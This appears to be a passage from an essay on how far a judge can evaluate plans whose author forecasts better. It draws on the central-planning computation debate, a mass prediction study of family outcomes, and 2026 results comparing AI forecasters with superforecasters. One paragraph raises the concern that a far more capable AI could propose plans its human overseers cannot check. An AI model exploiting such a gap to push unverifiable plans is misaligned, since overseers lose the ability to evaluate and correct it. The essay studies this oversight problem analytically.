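Drug regulators can't predict a drug's effects better than the company that developed it, but they can still approve treatments because they require companies to test them on people. Moore, Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the trials supporting new drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016 had a median cost of $19 million, and many drugs need more than one trial. The company pays for the evidence, and the regulator mainly needs to know how to tell a sound trial from a misleading one. This works because a company can give a drug to a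 few thousand volunteers, and compare them with similar people who didn't take it, before millions of others take it.

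## Economies and societies, where everyone predicts poorly

Drug regulators can wait for the results of a trial, but a government that decides what a country's factories will make has only one economy and can't rerun last year. Economists argued about whether anyone could plan under these conditions long before AI researchers took up the question. They disagreed about whether a central planner could get the necessary data, do the computation, and settle on an objective.

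### What a central planner would have to know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that a planner with all the relevant information and a settled set of preferences would face a problem of pure logic. He denied that any planner could have all that information. Much of it concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. This knowledge can't reach a central office as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality.

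Hayek thought that prices solve much of the problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know the cause. Each can plan with a model of one factory and a list of prices.

In *Against Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) defend computerized planning. They point out that firms now keep their input and output records in files they could easily send to a planner. Nobody knows every part that goes into an Airbus A340, for example, but a database lists them all. Cockshott and Cottrell also think that a price conveys less information than Hayek supposed. When tin becomes more expensive, even a manufacturer on the spot has to predict whether the shortage will last, because redesigning a product would be justified if reserves are running out but not if miners are on strike.

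They are probably right that much of what Hayek considered local knowledge is now easy to transmit. But a firm's records show what it did under past conditions, and a planner needs to know what it could do under different ones. The people who know this may also have reasons to lie. The statistician Cosma Shalizi observes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that there is no good mathematical way to deal with managers who misreport their resources and capacities. Someone judging a national plan has the same problem as its author, because both rely on reports from people whose honesty they can't easily check.

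### An hour or a thousand years

Other economists thought the calculation was the main obstacle. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist economy could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. In an essay published in 1967, he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer.

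Shalizi estimated the cost for a planner who wants the most valuable combination of outputs and whose constraints are all linear, so that twice as many towels always take twice as much cotton. With n variables, m constraints and a tolerated error of ε, the best guaranteed methods take a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

If m grows along with n, this rises roughly as n^3.5. A problem with a thousand times as many variables then takes about 30 billion times as long.

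The Soviet Union made about 12 million different products in 1983. Shalizi assumed that a computer could compute a plan with that many variables in one second, though the commercial software of 2012 needed a few minutes. A winter coat in Smolensk is no use to a buyer in Moscow, so the planner needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion variables, and computing a single plan would take 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because the computing time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error, ε.

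Estimates like this can become outdated quickly. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers and better methods had sped up the solution about 43 million times. A second improvement of that size would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about 12 minutes. Such an improvement isn't guaranteed, and a more detailed plan would need more variables, but the thousand years is not a permanent limit.

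Cockshott and Cottrell got a far lower figure by posing a different problem. In their small example, the planners want 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread for consumers. Baking the bread takes corn and coal, growing the corn takes iron tools, and making the iron takes more coal. The program adds up the direct inputs, then the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on until the totals stop changing. In all, the economy has to mine 34,896 tons of coal. In their tests, an inexpensive computer from 2004 did this calculation for a million products in 68 seconds. They estimated that ten million products would take about an hour on a 2006 processor, even if each product needed 2,000 different inputs.

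Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, replied that this calculation assumes the planners have already decided how much of everything to make and which available method to use for each product. The calculation adds up what a plan requires, which is only one step in choosing a plan.

His objection counts strongly against Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal, but it is encouraging for a judge. The time needed to add up a plan's requirements grows only in proportion to the plan's size. A plan with 12 billion variables would take about nine days at the speed of the 2004 test, given enough memory and the same number of inputs per product. The judge could then compare the totals with the country's resources. By these estimates, finding the best plan takes about 40,000 times as long as checking that a proposed one is feasible.

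The plan's author can even help the judge confirm that no better plan exists. Suppose a mill has 100 hours of machine time. A batch of sheets takes two hours and is worth 6, and a batch of towels takes one hour and is worth 2. The author proposes 50 batches of sheets, worth 300, and reports that an hour of machine time is worth 3. The judge can see that neither product earns more than 3 per hour, so no plan can earn more than 300. Economists call the value of an extra unit of a resource its *shadow price*. When everything is linear, a full list of shadow prices always allows such a proof.

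Real economies aren't linear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much half-empty as full, and Shalizi notes that no general-purpose method can optimize a plan with many fixed costs like this. Cockshott and Cottrell cite a proof that the exact equilibrium described in economics textbooks is NP-hard to find, so a market of millions of traders couldn't compute it any more than a planning office could. They conclude that planners should aim for something less exact.

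The dispute about computation continues in *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (Cwik and Engelhardt, 2023), which returns to Engelhardt's 2013 estimate that the 500 fastest supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion consumers. Cottrell challenged that estimate in 2021. The estimates in this dispute range from an hour to quintillions of years, so they can't all describe the same task. Much of the difference comes from how much each writer assumes has already been decided.

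### Who decides what a plan is for

In the robot experiments, a bad objective could ruin a planner's results even though everyone agreed on the goal. People in a society don't even agree on the goal. Shalizi points out that a firm can compare towels with diapers by asking which would earn more profit. The planners of a whole economy can't do this, because they set the prices that determine the profit.

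Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who developed linear programming, avoided the problem by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, for example three diapers for every towel, and maximizing the total. But somebody still has to choose the proportions. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in millions of details, and those choices also depend on values. Even a dictator wouldn't have real preferences about 12 million products. So a judge who predicted a plan's results perfectly might still reject it, even if its author sincerely thought it was good, and improving either one's world model wouldn't settle the disagreement.

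Cockshott and Cottrell keep a market for consumer goods to find out what people want. Shalizi also thinks an economy needs some feedback of this kind, since people make mistakes about what they will want. Planners can then correct their output after seeing what sells, much as a controller replans after each measurement. This works well for goods like towels, but a railway may take twenty years to build. Lange noted that current prices are a poor guide to such investments, because the investments change incomes, technology and what people want to buy. To make them, planners have to predict those changes.

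### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested how well researchers could predict what would happen to particular families. The data came from a study that had followed thousands of American children since their births around 2000. For 4,242 families, 160 teams received nearly 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted.

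The teams also received the true outcomes for half of the families, so that they could train their models. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen, using

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for every family scores about 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than the error from predicting the average.

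Many teams used elaborate machine-learning methods, but the best submissions predicted only slightly better than a simple regression the organizers used for comparison. The regression had four variables, three describing the mother when the child was born and one earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. Different methods also tended to make large errors about the same families, so choosing another algorithm wouldn't have helped much.

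The outcomes may still be predictable, since a few thousand families is a small sample for so many variables, and the surveys may have missed facts that mattered. But the teams had far more information about each family than officials usually have about the people their plans affect.

Predicting a total can also be much easier than predicting individual cases. Suppose each of 10,000 families has a 6 percent chance of eviction, and nothing reveals which ones are at greater risk. Nobody can say who will be evicted, but if the cases are independent, the total will be between about 550 and 650 in 95 out of 100 years. To plan emergency housing, an official needs only the total. However, a recession would raise the risk for all the families at once, and averaging over families doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether a recession will happen.

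### Error that nobody can remove

As with Chua and colleagues' two kinds of uncertainty, part of a forecaster's error comes from missing knowledge and part from chance. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the two parts add up neatly. Let p be the event's probability given everything knowable in advance, and let q be the forecast. If the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

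average squared error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term disappears when q equals p, but no forecaster can remove the second. If p is 30 percent, the best possible forecaster has an average squared error of 0.21. Someone who puts the probability at 40 percent has an error of 0.22, less than 5 percent larger.

Researchers can rarely measure the two terms separately, because they don't know p. With a new survey question, they might be able to predict some of what had looked like chance. Chaos seems to limit weather forecasts to about 15 days, beyond which they are no better than random. Nobody knows the equivalent limit for elections or unemployment.

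### The argument from shared ignorance

If everyone predicts an economy poorly, a plan's author may have little advantage over its judge. Suppose a city is considering a $35 million bus line that will bring benefits worth $100 million if enough people ride it and nothing otherwise. The author knows the chance of success is 30 percent, so the plan loses $5 million on average. The judge thinks the chance is 40 percent and approves it. The judge's worse prediction costs the city that $5 million, which is small compared with the uncertainty even the author faces, because the city will either gain $65 million or lose $35 million.

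By the same reasoning, the judge has grounds to distrust what the author promises. Suppose a ministry picks the reform with the highest forecast out of 100, and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.45 with the real results (an R² of about 0.2). Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for selecting plans, only about a fifth of the winning reform's forecast advantage over an average reform will be real, unless the ministry has already adjusted for this. A judge can make that correction without understanding the reform, but needs some record of how similar forecasts turned out.

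The argument supports the idea that a judge can predict worse than the plan's author and lose little, but it doesn't support ambitious plans. It also applies only to ignorance that the two share. Anyone who knows a little economics can foresee some consequences, such as shortages when a government fixes the price of bread far below its cost, and a judge who doesn't know this can lose a great deal. The loss also depends on the stakes. In the bus example, the loss from a wrong verdict can't exceed the judge's error in the probability multiplied by the $100 million at stake, but if a plan could destroy a country's banking system, an error of one percentage point might be very expensive.

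A more serious objection is that perhaps only humans predict societies poorly. Yudkowsky's argument about plans that people can't check concerns an AI that understands the world much better than they do. If such an AI could predict how a society would respond to a reform, it would have an advantage over the people judging its plan, and human failures at prediction would not be evidence against his argument.

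### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasting tournaments give some idea of whether AI can already predict what people can't. The usual standard is the *superforecaster*, someone with an exceptionally accurate record on questions about politics, economics and other current events. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

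ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced the results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. In Cassi's system, several language models research each question, then another model analyzes their reasoning and gives a final probability.

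The superforecasters last made predictions for the institute in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges this weakness in the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the announcement on these grounds. The criticism is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

About half of the test's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price on these questions. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A forecaster can therefore do well on this part of the test by copying the market, which already combines the judgments of many people.

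In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants had forecast outcomes such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such tournament successes to exhibition results.

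Metaculus also runs a more direct comparison between AI systems and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. On the individual leaderboard, four of the professionals still ranked above every AI system. In February, Metaculus (2026) published a projection that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

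These results show the best AI systems predicting about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months, but not yet predicting what people can't. If progress stops here, it may be because people were already close to the limit of what anyone can know. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study that supports this view, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports and 6 percent on movie earnings.

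The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, replies that the gain on sports was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Sports leagues also try to keep games unpredictable by matching teams evenly. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. The recent trend fits either view, because a system on its way past human performance and one about to level off would both have scores like these.

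For now, someone judging a plan can use much the same forecasters as the plan's author. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. This protects the judge only if the author has no better forecaster, but a developer could use a stronger system privately before selling access to it.

### Forecasting an event and predicting an effect

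Most tournament questions ask whether something will happen. Someone judging a plan needs to know what difference the plan would make, and an excellent forecaster of events could get that wrong. Suppose a central bank is considering a cut in interest rates, and the following invented figures are accurate:

| Situation | Share of years | How often the bank cuts rates | Unemployment rises after a cut | Unemployment rises without a cut |
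|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession coming | 20% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| No recession coming | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The bank mostly cuts rates when a recession is already coming, so unemployment rises in about 45 percent of the years when it cuts rates and in 17 percent of the years when it doesn't. A forecaster who gives those two numbers is accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that cuts cause unemployment. A cut lowers the risk whether or not a recession is coming. If the bank always cut rates, unemployment would rise in 20 percent of years, and if it never did, in 28 percent.

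Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes two steps between forecasting events and predicting effects. The first is to answer conditional questions, such as how likely unemployment is to rise if the central bank cuts rates. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts thought AI had probably improved since but was still worse than the best superforecasters.

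The second step is to separate cause from coincidence. The table does this by putting years with and without a coming recession in separate rows. Ten yes-or-no factors would make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human forecaster but not for an AI. The method works only if the forecaster has thought of the right factors. Someone who left out the coming recession would give the same misleading answer no matter how many other factors they included.

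Predictions of effects are also much harder to score. Tournament organizers can wait to see whether unemployment rises, but they can never observe what would have happened that year if the bank had made the other choice. A planner with a simulator can try both choices from the same starting point. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. These tests will show how much accuracy forecasters lose when they predict effects instead of events, at least in a world with known rules.

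Long-term effects are even harder to test, since modern AI is too new for anyone to have checked its twenty-year predictions. A government can try some policies in a few randomly chosen towns and compare them with the rest, which gives anyone judging the policies direct evidence without requiring much of a world model. It can't test a national currency or a constitution this way.
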